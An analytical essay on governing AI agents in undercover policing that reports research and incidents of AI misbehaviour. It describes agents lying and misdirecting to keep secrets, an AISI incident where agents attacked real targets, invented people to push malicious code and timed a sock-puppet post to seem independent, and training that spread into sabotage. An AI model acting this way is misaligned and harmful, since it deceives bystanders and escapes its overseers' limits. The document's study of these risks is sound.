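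When a record is in doubt, courts usually question the person who made it. An officer testifies under oath, faces cross-examination and risks prosecution for perjury. A model can also answer questions about what it did, but Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

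Investigators can put an AI agent back into an earlier situation and test it again, which they can't do with a human witness. Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to chosen moments in the episode, changed the evidence in front of it and watched what it did next. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. A defense lawyer could use the same method to test whether an AI agent would have kept pressing a reluctant suspect. But this works only if someone has kept the exact model and its data. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their message archive to protect the people in it, and Google has since retired the model they used, so not even they can run their system again. A covert operation that comes to trial two years later could face the same problem, so the duty to keep records should include the model itself.

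An AI agent cannot be punished as an undercover officer can. An officer who lies to a judge can lose his career, pension and freedom, and may also feel bound by an oath. Software has none of these to lose, and switching it off has no deterrent effect. But it also cannot take a bribe or fall in love with a target, both familiar ways for undercover operations to go wrong. Any sanction has to fall on the people who approved, built or supervised the agent, and they will be careful only if others can tell from the log which of them made the mistake.

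### Obedience to limits

An approval might allow an AI agent not to disclose that it is an AI, but forbid it to deny this when asked. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how well models keep to such a limit. They used 20 different wordings to ask six models whether they were AI, under four kinds of instruction. When the instructions described a helpful assistant, most of the models admitted it almost every time. When the instructions gave them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most admitted it less than half the time. When ordered not to reveal that they were AI, all six admitted it less than 1.5 percent of the time in text.

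The researchers counted evasive answers as failures too, so not all the failures were outright denials. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer models have overtaken, and the test covered single questions in English. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who relies on instructions to enforce the limit. In many cases, models broke it when given only a persona, with no order to conceal anything. Adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" did not fix the problem, because disclosure stayed under 25 percent when the models were also ordered to hide that they were AI.

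Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models a less direct question, how they had acquired their knowledge. Without a professional role, they acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 percent of answers. Given the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, musician or small business owner, they did so in 36.2 percent, and some invented a medical residency. The rate was 60 percent for the financial advisor but 24 percent for the neurosurgeon. Larger models disclosed this only slightly more often than small ones.

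In a second experiment, Diep tried to restore honesty while keeping the neurosurgeon role. Telling the models to prioritize honesty raised disclosure only from 22.7 to 26.2 percent. The instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 percent, although the effect varied widely and a few models disclosed less often. A limit on an AI agent therefore has to name the exact situation it covers, and the principal has to test it with the cover identity the agent will use.

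These experiments assigned a false role, but *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gave its agents only an ordinary office task and a secret to keep. In a simulated company, AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them. One of the two women must work with him, and the agents' instructions forbid revealing what employees say in private. When another agent demands a reason for the refusal, Alice's or Carol's agent can lie, reveal the secret, decline to explain or give in.

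Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of them misled their colleagues without being told to. Forty-one made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 misdirected their colleagues by offering a true fact as though it were their real reason. Among the closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misdirected in 11. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol avoided deception in 11 of 20 cases, but when the researchers gave it a convenient excuse, a meeting it could easily have moved, it used the excuse in 8 of 10 runs.

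Stricter secrecy instructions made the agents less honest. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71 percent revealed the reason and 38 percent avoided deception. With a strong instruction, 1 percent revealed the reason and 21 percent avoided deception. Telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf did not help, since 30 of 100 made false claims with that instruction and 28 without it. Taraz and colleagues caution that one scenario cannot establish how often models deceive in general. Still, any agent with a cover identity must keep a secret while doing a task, so it will be under the same pressure to invent something.

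The agents in that office were dealing with other software, but in July 2026, agents that AISI was testing deceived real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, without any instruction to deceive, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

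After someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent posted from a second account to defend it. The part of the technical report that software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, which describes delaying this post so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated" (Willison, 2026). Another human reviewer had to reject the code. One agent also left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

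Taraz and colleagues, discussing the report, note that the agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away signs that the people were real. AISI calls the evidence mixed and does not know how far the agents understood what they were doing. Even this uncertainty undermines a rule about conduct, because "Do not deceive bystanders" protects nobody if the agent takes every bystander for a character in an exercise. An undercover officer may break that rule, but he will not doubt that the suspect's sister exists. Limits on whom an agent may contact should therefore be built into the network and the accounts it can use, so that they apply whatever the agent believes is real.

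### Whether permitted deception spreads

A developer that trained a model to keep up cover identities in approved operations would also have to ask what else the model had learned. The best-known reason for concern is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year, Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research in tests.

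*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions and practice instead of training. Its agents competed for contracts by describing what they could do. Explicit permission to deceive raised the share of GPT-5's turns that contained deception from 64 to 78 percent. Agents that had developed a deceptive strategy in one scenario also won with it in nine others, more reliably than agents with honest strategies did. This is limited evidence of spillover because all nine scenarios were contests of the same type. It shows that a strategy of lying to customers transfers between similar contests, but not that an agent that lies to customers will lie to its principal. The models also deceived in at least 84 percent of sessions without permission, so there were few honest sessions for permission to change.

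The best evidence on the other side comes from the same training experiments. When Betley and colleagues repeated theirs with users who asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not misbehave more broadly. The Anthropic researchers told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the sabotage and deception elsewhere disappeared. On this view, the damage comes from a model learning to do something its other training taught it was wrong, and honest permission prevents that damage. Diep's results also suggest that instructions alone affect only the conversation they are given in, since models that invented surgical careers in one conversation almost always acknowledged being AI in another.

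The disagreement is about whether approval of a covert operation would affect what a model learns in the same way as the security class. The student in the class wants the insecure code and nobody is deceived, but a covert operation deceives a suspect and may harm them. A model could learn that deception is acceptable when a court has approved it, or it could learn the looser rule that deception is acceptable when someone in charge says so. Anyone could exploit the looser rule by copying the wording of an approval.

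A police force can reduce the danger by keeping the covert model away from the public and from the force's other work, but the model still has to report to the officers who run it. To find out whether it would report honestly, researchers would have to train a model to deceive targets under a documented approval, then check whether it tells its supervisors the truth about an operation that went badly. *Trilemma* gives some reason to expect dishonest reports. Twenty agents recognized in their reasoning that a claim was false before they made it, and 18 of them then argued themselves out of the doubt.

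## Permission in advance: how undercover police operations are approved

Police in the United States and the United Kingdom can send an officer to befriend a suspect under a false name without a warrant, though they would normally need one to search the suspect's house or tap his phone. German police need a prosecutor's consent, and for some operations a court's as well. In all three countries, officials who want the case solved usually make the first decision, so the written rules they have to follow matter a great deal.

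### Why American police rarely need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect what a suspect freely tells a false friend. While James Hoffa, the president of the Teamsters union, was on trial in Nashville, a local union official named Edward Partin kept visiting his hotel suite and told federal agents what he heard there about plans to bribe jurors. The Court reasoned that Hoffa had relied on his trust in Partin, not on the privacy of the suite, and that the Constitution does not protect "a wrongdoer's misplaced belief" that a confidant will keep quiet. On the same day, in *Lewis v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had invited a federal agent into his home to sell him drugs, after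 the agent lied about who he was.

In *United States v. White* (1971), an informant carried a hidden radio transmitter while agents listened in. Four justices reasoned that anyone who risks a companion repeating a conversation also risks the companion transmitting it. Two more supported the result on other grounds, and lower courts have followed the reasoning of the four. Justice John Harlan dissented and would have required a warrant. He feared that if secret recording became prevalent, it would "smother that spontaneity" on which ordinary talk depends.

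These cases probably cover an AI agent too. A suspect who types a confession to a stranger has volunteered it, and under *White* it doesn't matter what equipment receives it. A defense lawyer's best reply is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court required a warrant for a week of phone location records even though the phone company already held them. One reason was that such tracking had become "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient," which is also true of conversations run by software. But people choose what to say in a chat, whereas their phones produce location records without any such choice, so most judges would probably still follow *Hoffa*.

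The Constitution sets some limits. Once prosecutors have charged someone, the police may not use a secret agent to draw out statements about that charge without a lawyer present. Courts in a few states, including Alaska, read their state constitutions as requiring a warrant when a participant secretly records a conversation for the police. Courts also restrict entrapment. Otherwise, each agency sets its own rules for approving undercover operations.

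### How the FBI approves an operation

Congress has never given the FBI a general charter. The bureau instead works under guidelines from the Attorney General, as the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General explains in its review *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance*. The department's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992) set out the system for undercover work, and a later edition kept the same levels of approval. An undercover operation is a series of related contacts under a false identity, generally more than three with the people under investigation.

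The special agent in charge, who heads a field office, must approve every operation there in writing. The agent has to explain why the suspected crime warrants investigation, what earlier inquiries the office has made, how likely the operation is to produce evidence and how the office will minimize intrusion. If the office expects nothing sensitive, this approval is enough for six months, and the office can renew it for another six. In 1992, an office could spend up to $40,000 on an operation without asking headquarters, or $100,000 in a drug case.

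Headquarters must approve operations that involve "sensitive circumstances." Some of these concern the target, such as a politician, a foreign government, a church, a political organization or a news outlet. Others concern what the agent will do, such as commit a serious crime, sit in on a suspect's meeting with his lawyer, or pose as a doctor or journalist when an outsider might confide in them. Lying about a real third person without that person's consent also requires approval. An AI agent that improvises could do this without anyone planning it, for instance by falsely telling a suspect that his neighbor had bought drugs from it.

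For a sensitive operation, the field office sends headquarters an application and a letter from a federal prosecutor. The prosecutor must agree that the plan is legal and, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, that its likely benefits outweigh its costs and the risk of harm. The application then goes to the Undercover Review Committee, made up of FBI employees and lawyers from the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The committee can recommend approval only by consensus. If one of the lawyers objects, the head of the Criminal Division can take up the objection, and if the FBI still wants to proceed, only the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General can allow the operation.

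An assistant director usually makes the final decision. But the FBI's director or one of two top deputies must personally approve any plan to infiltrate a group in a domestic security investigation, and any plan that carries a significant risk of violence or financial loss. In an emergency, the head of a field office can approve even these operations alone, but must apply to headquarters within 48 hours.

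The Criminal Division's lawyers have reason to be careful, since prosecutors will have to defend the operation in court. But these lawyers work for the same department as the FBI, and the committee's annual report goes to senior officials, not to the public. The guidelines also state that they create no enforceable rights, so a person whom the FBI deceived without the required approval cannot win a case by proving that the bureau broke its own rules.

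### How British police approve an operation

In Britain, the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) governs undercover work. It covers any "covert human intelligence source" (CHIS), a person who forms or keeps up a relationship to obtain information secretly. An undercover officer is a "relevant source," and police need more senior approval to use one than to use a civilian informant.

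Even so, the Act does not make approval compulsory. The *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), written by the Home Office, the interior ministry, for police and other public bodies, calls it "advisable." Police seek approval because the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and approval gives them a legal basis for intruding on it. The Home Office considers that a covert relationship can be an intrusion even if the officer learns nothing private, because the Convention also protects the freedom to form relationships.

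Suppose a police force wants an officer to befriend a man who seems to be selling guns online. An investigator writes an application describing the suspected crime, the reasons for working covertly, what the officer would do and who else it may affect. The Home Office requires the application to be fair and balanced and to include information that weakens the case. The investigator supplies the facts and someone else judges whether they justify the deception, under the College of Policing's professional guidance for England and Wales, *Undercover policing* (2021).

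That person is the authorizing officer, who must hold at least the rank of assistant chief constable and should, where possible, be independent of the investigation. In an urgent case, a superintendent can approve the operation for 72 hours. The authorizing officer decides whether the operation is necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act, such as detecting crime, protecting national security or collecting taxes. To judge proportionality, the officer weighs the intrusion against what the police hope to achieve. An operation is not proportionate if the police could reasonably get the same information in a less intrusive way, and the seriousness of the crime does not by itself make it proportionate.

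The authorizing officer must also consider bystanders. If the gun seller's sister is likely to chat with the undercover officer, the police must state this in the application and explain how they will limit the effect on her. If they intend to befriend her to reach her brother, the Home Office no longer treats her as a bystander, and the authorizing officer must directly justify deceiving her.

The force reports its decision within seven days to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the use of covert powers. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, may comment, but the officer can already be at work. The approval lasts 12 months. A force that may want longer must tell IPCO after nine months, and an inspector then examines the operation's records and writes a report. IPCO's *Covert human intelligence sources* lists what inspectors look for,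 including whether the force has fully documented every contact with the source. At about 11 months the chief constable considers a renewal, which cannot take effect until a judicial commissioner approves it. The force may appeal a refusal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads IPCO.

The 12 months are cumulative, so a force that withdraws an officer after six months and sends the same officer back a year later has only six months left. But most operations end before they need a judge's approval. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* found that forces cancelled most authorizations within the first year. Police need a judge's approval from the start only in special cases, such as when the officer is likely to obtain a suspect's communications with his lawyer.

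Local councils in England and Wales have less freedom than the police to run undercover operations. A council must get a magistrate's approval before it sends someone to befriend a shopkeeper suspected of selling alcohol to children, but a police force can keep an officer inside a gang for most of a year without a judge's approval. The Home Office expects councils and courts to arrange for magistrates to hear applications outside office hours, so urgency does not fully explain the difference.

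### When German police need a court

Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure defines an undercover investigator as a police officer who works under a lasting false identity. The police may use one only against serious crime, such as drug trafficking or organized gang crime, and only if other methods would be hopeless or much harder. The public prosecutor must consent in writing and set a time limit. In an emergency the police can begin without this consent, but they must stop if the prosecutor does not give it within three working days.

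A prosecutor's consent is enough while the officer is finding out who belongs to a criminal scene. A court must also agree if the operation targets a particular suspect or the officer will enter a home that is not open to the public. In an emergency, the prosecutor alone can approve either kind of operation for up to three working days.

An officer who only poses as a drug buyer once or twice does not count as an undercover investigator and needs neither form of consent. In deciding who does count, the Federal Court of Justice considers, among other things, whether the job goes beyond a few specific acts and whether the officer will have to deceive an indefinite number of people. An AI persona in a public forum would be deceiving an indefinite number of people from its first day, even if each conversation was trivial.

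| System | First approval | When someone higher or outside must agree | Length of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Head of a field office | Headquarters, for sensitive circumstances, higher spending or more than a year | Six months, renewable |
| UK police | Assistant chief constable | A judge, after 12 months in total or for privileged and confidential material | 12 months |
| German police | Prosecutor | A court, for a particular suspect or entry into a private home | Set by the prosecutor |

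### Whether software can be "a person"

Under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA), "a person" is a source if "he" establishes or maintains a relationship for a covert purpose. The Act extends "person" to organizations but does not mention machines. Its section on approvals calls the source "an individual" and requires the police to make someone responsible for the source's "security and welfare." Software has no welfare in the sense Parliament meant, so a chat program is almost certainly not a source.

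A force could argue that the officer who runs the program is the source, just as he would be if he typed the messages himself. The Home Office code gives this view some support, because it applies to any official who "conducts activity on the internet" that may bring him into contact with people who do not know who he is. The argument is convincing when the officer chooses the suspect, sets up the persona and reads the replies. It is much weaker when the program finds its own contacts and holds 400 chats overnight, because it is hard to see how an officer could maintain a relationship with someone he has never heard of.

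The force could instead treat the program as surveillance equipment. As passed in 2000, the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* defined surveillance to include listening to people's conversations, and a surveillance device as any apparatus designed or adapted for use in surveillance. For most covert surveillance outside homes and private vehicles, the police need only a superintendent's approval, which lasts three months and can be renewed without a judge. But unlike a hidden microphone, an AI agent asks questions, flatters and persuades. The approval process for surveillance concentrates on the private information the police may obtain and barely covers how they treat the person they are talking to.

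If neither argument succeeds, the force has not automatically broken the law, because approval is optional. But it would have no clear legal basis for intruding on private life, and a defendant could challenge the evidence on that ground. Until Parliament amends the Act, the safest course is to treat the supervising officer as the source and to refuse approval for any program unless a named officer follows its conversations. Inspectors will ask about such programs, since IPCO (2025) announced that it wants to know how AI may increase the number of people public authorities can investigate.

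German law is less open to argument because it defines an undercover investigator as a police officer. That makes the provision a poor basis for the AI Act's police exception, even under the European Commission's looser reading of what the authorizing law must say.

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that people generally have no protected trust in the identity of someone they know only online, because they cannot check it. A German prosecutor might therefore argue that an online chat needs no special authority. The court's reasoning is weaker now that Article 50 applies. People in the EU still cannot verify a stranger's name, but the law now gives them a reason to expect to be told when they are talking to a machine.

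### What one approval should cover

A British authorization covers a specified activity by a specified person in a specified operation. These are hard to separate for a human officer, who plays one role for a few people at a time. But a single AI model can play thousands of personas, and many copies of the model can share one persona, so whoever writes the approval has to decide whether to count models, copies or personas.

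Approving a model is like training and accrediting officers before undercover work. It can show that the model keeps to its limits, but not that a particular suspect is worth deceiving. Even as a test of the model it is incomplete, because in the experiments with professional roles, a model's honesty about being an AI changed with the role it was playing.

Approving a persona seems closer to approving an officer, and the Home Office already has a rule for personas that several officers share. The authorization must identify each officer and describe the conduct and risks separately. For software, that would mean recording the model, its version and its instructions, so that an inspector could tell which of them produced a given message. But approving a persona does not limit how many people it can be used on. It also creates a loophole in the 12-month limit, because the Home Office lets a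 force start a new period against the same suspect if it sends officers who have not worked on that investigation. Few forces would do this just to avoid a judge when a new officer needs months of preparation, but they could create a new persona in minutes.

Authorizing a whole operation suits the early stage of online work, when the police do not yet know whom they are looking for. The Home Office gives the example of "Operation Detect," in which officers engage with groups suspected of sharing indecent images of children. When officers identify particular suspects who require closer contact, the authorizing officer must decide whether to continue under the same authorization or start a separate operation. A separate operation against specific people normally needs a new authorization.

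Proportionality has to be judged separately for each target, because only evidence about that person can justify intruding on them. The approval should therefore name the people the agent may cultivate and count the 12 months separately for each of them, whichever personas the police use. Sometimes the approval may have to describe people instead of naming them. The Home Office accepts an authorization against "Mr X and his close associates," under which an informant can befriend an associate the police had not identified at the start. One informant will meet only a handful of these associates, but an AI agent could write to everyone in Mr X's contact list within a day, so an approval that describes people also needs to limit their number.

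### A thousand personas and ten renewals a month

In Britain, applications to renew an undercover officer's deployment rose from about six a month in 2023 to over ten a month in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). For each one, IPCO inspects the operation, writes a report and obtains a judicial commissioner's decision.

Approvals last one year, so if British police ran 1,000 AI personas, each needing its own renewal, IPCO would have to process about 83 renewals a month to keep them all in use. At ten a month, it would take more than eight years to renew each persona once.

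The calculation has two weaknesses. IPCO received ten applications a month, but it may have been able to handle more. And if forces cancelled most personas within a year, as they do with officers, far fewer than 1,000 would come up for renewal. If 800 were cancelled, IPCO would need 20 months for the rest at ten a month, which is still too long. Early cancellation is hardly reassuring, though, because police could use it to avoid the queue before a judge had to consider the personas.

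More money would help IPCO, but the government cut its budget for 2025/26 by about 4 percent, to £15.31 million. IPCO has reduced the number of judicial commissioners and the days they work. It warned that further cuts might make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

IPCO authorized over 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, most of them requests for communications data, such as records of who phoned whom. Staff decide most of these requests, with a six-hour target for the urgent ones that reach them. A similar office could process thousands of requests to use AI personas, but nobody could assess them well from a short form. Unlike a request for existing phone records, a request to deceive someone depends on a prediction of how a relationship will develop.

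The other way to save time is class-wide approval, in which one decision covers many conversations of the same type. British law allows one authorization to cover several sources if their activities, subjects and risks are the same. Copies of an AI agent running on the same instructions meet much of this condition better than a group of officers could. With class-wide approval, a judge can also study the model, the cover story and the test results once in depth instead of skimming them 1,000 times.

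IPCO has had concerns about broad approvals, though. In 2024 it criticized what it called a "quasi-thematic" surveillance authorization obtained by the prison service of England and Wales. The application did not clearly describe the equipment or identify where it would go. IPCO accepted that the prison service may have wanted flexibility, but found too little detail to show that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. IPCO has also questioned the list of purposes for which intelligence agencies may examine communications they intercept in bulk. Nobody has ever applied to modify a purpose on that list, which may mean that some are too general to ever need changing. IPCO accepts that the agencies may need broad wording to respond quickly to a crisis.

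Class-wide approval is worst for people the police have no reason to suspect. If an AI agent chats with 10,000 members of a forum and 50 offer to sell it weapons, the other 9,950 have each talked to a police agent without any official having considered whether it should approach them. The force could not dismiss them as bystanders, because under the Home Office's code, deliberately approaching someone who is not a suspect is intended intrusion.

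A two-stage system would keep some individual scrutiny. A judge would approve the first stage for the whole class, allowing short opening conversations on fixed subjects with a limited number of people for a few weeks. An authorizing officer would then decide, person by person, whether the agent could go further with each of the 50. Fifty decisions are manageable, and by then the police would have evidence to weigh. The judge could also read a random sample of the other conversations before renewing the first stage. This system would still protect the other 9,950 less than individual approval would, so the police should use it only for serious crimes that they cannot investigate by approaching fewer people.

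### What carries over to AI agents

The rules for how officials reach a decision apply unchanged to AI agents, because people will still make the decision. A request to use an AI agent should include the evidence against using one, and the person who approves it should not be running the investigation. The FBI's rule that objecting lawyers can send a dispute up to the Attorney General would be just as useful for AI agents.

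If police use AI agents undercover, the test of necessity and proportionality should also require them to show separately why they need a false identity, why a machine has to use it, and why the machine must deny being one if asked. They should also have to justify the total number of people the agent will contact, since a thousand conversations that each seem proportionate can add up to mass surveillance. The FBI would have to reconsider its threshold of three contacts. If it counted contacts separately for each person, an AI agent could approach thousands of people three times each without the rules treating any of it as an operation.

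Limits that depend on human work being expensive or slow fail for AI agents. At the 3.9 cents per model call that Wellyanto and colleagues paid, the $40,000 that an FBI field office could spend in 1992 would buy about a million calls. The British requirement for a very senior officer's personal approval restrains the police partly because an assistant chief constable has time to consider only a limited number of cases. One who had to approve hundreds of targets a week would soon sign the forms without reading them.

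## What undercover agents may not do, and how police use AI personas

An undercover officer with valid approval may lie about his name, his job and why he wants to buy a gun. But he may not wear down a reluctant person until they agree to sell him one, which courts call entrapment. Police also need specific permission to break the law under cover, and British officers may not start sexual relationships with the people they deceive.

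### Offering an opportunity and creating a crime

American federal courts decide entrapment mainly by the defendant's state of mind. *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerned Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer who had bought two magazines of naked boys in 1984, when federal law allowed it. Congress changed the law soon after, and postal inspectors found his name on the seller's mailing list. For 26 months, two government agencies wrote to him as five invented organizations and a pen pal, asking about his tastes and urging him to stand up to censorship. When they finally offered him illegal material, he ordered it. Agents who searched his house found only the two old magazines and what the government had sent him.

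The Supreme Court overturned Jacobson's conviction 5–4. It held that prosecutors must prove the defendant was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him, and they could not show that Jacobson's disposition was independent of the 26 months of letters the government had sent him. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because the government had offered him illegal material only twice and he had ordered it both times. Police may still make a simple offer under the ruling. The majority wrote that if Jacobson had promptly accepted one at the start, his readiness would have been ample proof of his disposition. Federal courts also don't require police to suspect someone before making an offer.

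English judges focus more on what the police did. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on two drug cases together. In one, police suspected people were dealing heroin from a pub in Guildford. Someone there gave an undercover officer Looseley's phone number. The officer rang and asked for heroin, and Looseley sold him some. In the other, officers sold a man cheap contraband cigarettes and asked him for heroin. He said he wasn't into heroin, but he eventually got them some. The Lords upheld Looseley's conviction and agreed with the trial judge who had stopped the other prosecution. Under the ruling, police may offer "an unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime, of the kind any customer might offer. They also need a good reason, which can be suspicion of a place such as the pub, and they may not test people's virtue at random.

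The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar view in *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998). Two officers were looking for a small dealer's supplier, and an acquaintance led them to Francisco Teixeira de Castro, who had no criminal record and no drugs at home. They asked him for heroin and he got it from someone else. The Court found that the officers had incited the crime instead of investigating passively, which made his trial unfair.

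The FBI's rules on inducements are stricter than American law. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's 1992 guidelines, an official may approve offering someone an inducement to break the law only if the person can tell that the activity is illegal, the inducement is justifiable for that type of crime, and it is likely to reveal illegal activity. There must also be some indication that the person commits such crimes, or the operation must be set up in a way that should attract only people already inclined to commit them. According to the guidelines, the law does not require this last condition. Only the FBI's director can waive it, to protect life or prevent other serious harm.

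### Crimes committed under cover

An officer who buys drugs from a dealer commits a crime unless someone has authorized the purchase. The FBI calls acts that would be crimes without authorization "otherwise illegal activity." It allows them only to get evidence that it can't reasonably get another way, to keep up a cover identity, or to prevent death or serious injury. The head of a field office can approve minor crimes and some specific acts, such as buying stolen goods. Felonies need approval from headquarters, as do other sensitive operations.

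No official, however senior, may authorize an FBI undercover employee to take part in violence except in self-defense, carry out an illegal search, or instigate a crime except as the entrapment rules allow. An employee who unexpectedly has to break the law must try to consult a supervisor. If that isn't possible, and there is an immediate and grave threat to life, safety or property, the employee may go ahead as long as he tries to prevent any violence. The bureau may authorize the act afterward.

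In the UK, the Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 created criminal conduct authorizations, which make the conduct they describe lawful and so protect the officer or informant from prosecution and civil claims. The police must notify a judicial commissioner within seven days but do not need a judge's approval first. Parliament included no list of forbidden crimes, although Canada has one for its intelligence service. The government argued that a gang could use such a list to test a suspected informant by ordering him to commit a crime on it. Human rights law still applies, but in practice the terms of the authorization set the limit on what an officer may do.

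Vague wording is therefore a serious fault. In its report on 2024, IPCO found that authorizations for undercover officers were generally good, but that some described the crimes only in general terms, although the code of practice requires "clear parameters." Police commonly authorize informants to conceal police payments while claiming state benefits, and IPCO warned them not to treat these authorizations as mere administration. A human officer with a vague authorization can phone his supervisor to ask whether it covers buying a second gun, but an AI agent may guess and carry on.

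### The ban on sexual relationships

The College of Policing's guidance for England and Wales bars undercover officers from ever forming an intimate sexual relationship with a target or anyone else they meet on the job, and nobody will authorize one. An officer who has sex anyway, for instance because he fears immediate danger if he refuses, must report it as soon as he can. The rule is absolute because earlier undercover officers lived for years with women who did not know they were police.

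American law is looser. In *United States v. Simpson* (1987), a federal appeals court let a prosecution go ahead even though an FBI informant had begun a sexual relationship with the target. The FBI's 1992 guidelines do not mention sexual relationships.

An AI agent can't have sex, so it could obey the literal British ban while a suspect fell in love with it. Part of the harm the ban addresses is that a deceived person becomes attached to someone who does not exist, which can happen through text alone. But a filter against all sexual language would go too far, since a suspect's sexual messages to a supposed child are often the evidence that police need. A workable rule would forbid the agent to declare love, promise a future together or encourage dependence, and would require a human to step in when a target becomes attached to it.

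### Pictures for officers

Police use of AI to make pictures for human officers has been far more visible than its use to hold conversations. The practice goes back to Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old Filipina girl that the Dutch children's charity Terre des Hommes created in 2013. The charity's staff operated the character and typed its messages in chat rooms. In ten weeks, about 20,000 people contacted it, and the charity gave police details of 1,000 who had offered money for sexual acts on a webcam.

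A later version, Sweetie 2.0, was meant to let a chatbot handle the conversations. It exposed a gap in several countries' laws, which punished soliciting a child only if the child was real. In 2019, the Netherlands extended the offense to soliciting a virtual child.

*Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that Connecticut officers altered their faces with AI "age-regression technology" to pose as minors. In one case, a 24-year-old man solicited an officer who looked 14 on video, and police charged him with enticing a minor and an attempted offense against a child.

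*Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a case from Livonia, Michigan. An officer working with the FBI set up a dating app profile for "Caleb," with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy and no age. A man wrote to Caleb, and they moved to WhatsApp, where the man asked Caleb's age within minutes. The officer answered that Caleb was 15, and the man replied that he was interested. After days of sexual messages, the man drove to meet Caleb, and police arrested him when he arrived. According to the officer's affidavit, the man, who worked at a high school, later confessed.

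An entrapment defense would be difficult here because the man made the first contact, learned the persona's age early and kept going. However, the person in a generated picture has no true age, and a defendant might claim that the person looked 20. Stating the age clearly in the chat mostly solves that problem and satisfies the FBI's requirement that the illegality be reasonably clear.

Generated pictures also avoid the risks of using a real person's photographs. In 2010 a federal drug agent took photographs from a woman's seized phone and used them on a fake Facebook page in her name. This could have made her a target for dealers, and the government later paid her $134,000. In Livonia, a human officer also chose every word, so a court can ask her why she wrote what she did.

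### Overwatch

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells Overwatch, software that offers police "lifelike virtual agents" to contact suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in April 2025 that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The company also gave a presentation to the Texas Department of Public Safety. Its intended targets included drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists.

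The best-documented customer is Pinal County, Arizona. According to Liberty Nation, which relies on Wired's reporting, the county signed a $360,000 contract funded by a state anti-human-trafficking grant. The contract covered round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media, and up to 50 AI personas for three categories of investigation. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* puts the cost at nearly $500,000. Yuma County, also in Arizona, paid $10,000 for a trial in 2023 and did not renew.

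As of summer 2024, 404 Media knew of no arrest that had resulted from Overwatch. Pinal County's sheriff also reported none after six months of use, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. The Marshall Project (2025) listed Overwatch among the ways police are changing how they engage with suspects. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) featured a company offering AI personas to departments across the country. Two months later, Cole wrote that border departments still use AI personas to monitor protesters and activists, but all the arrests in her article came from AI pictures or video.

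The company says it wants to bring traffickers to justice and help victims who would otherwise remain in their hands, and that disclosing its methods could endanger them. There is a real need for this work. CBS News' *Stamford, Conn., police say undercover sting operation against internet predators* reported in November 2026 that one city's sting had led to more than two dozen arrests that year. Software could stay online all night in several languages, which a small department can't have an officer do, and it could save every message for the defense to read.

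Critics object to the secrecy as well as the deception. When a member of Pinal County's governing board asked how the program worked, the chief deputy replied, "I can't get into great detail because it's essentially trade secrets." *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* reports that Koebler asked the county for the instructions and training materials and was refused. The Blaze objects that police can use the personas to talk to suspects without a warrant. That is true, but under *Hoffa* a human officer would not need one either.

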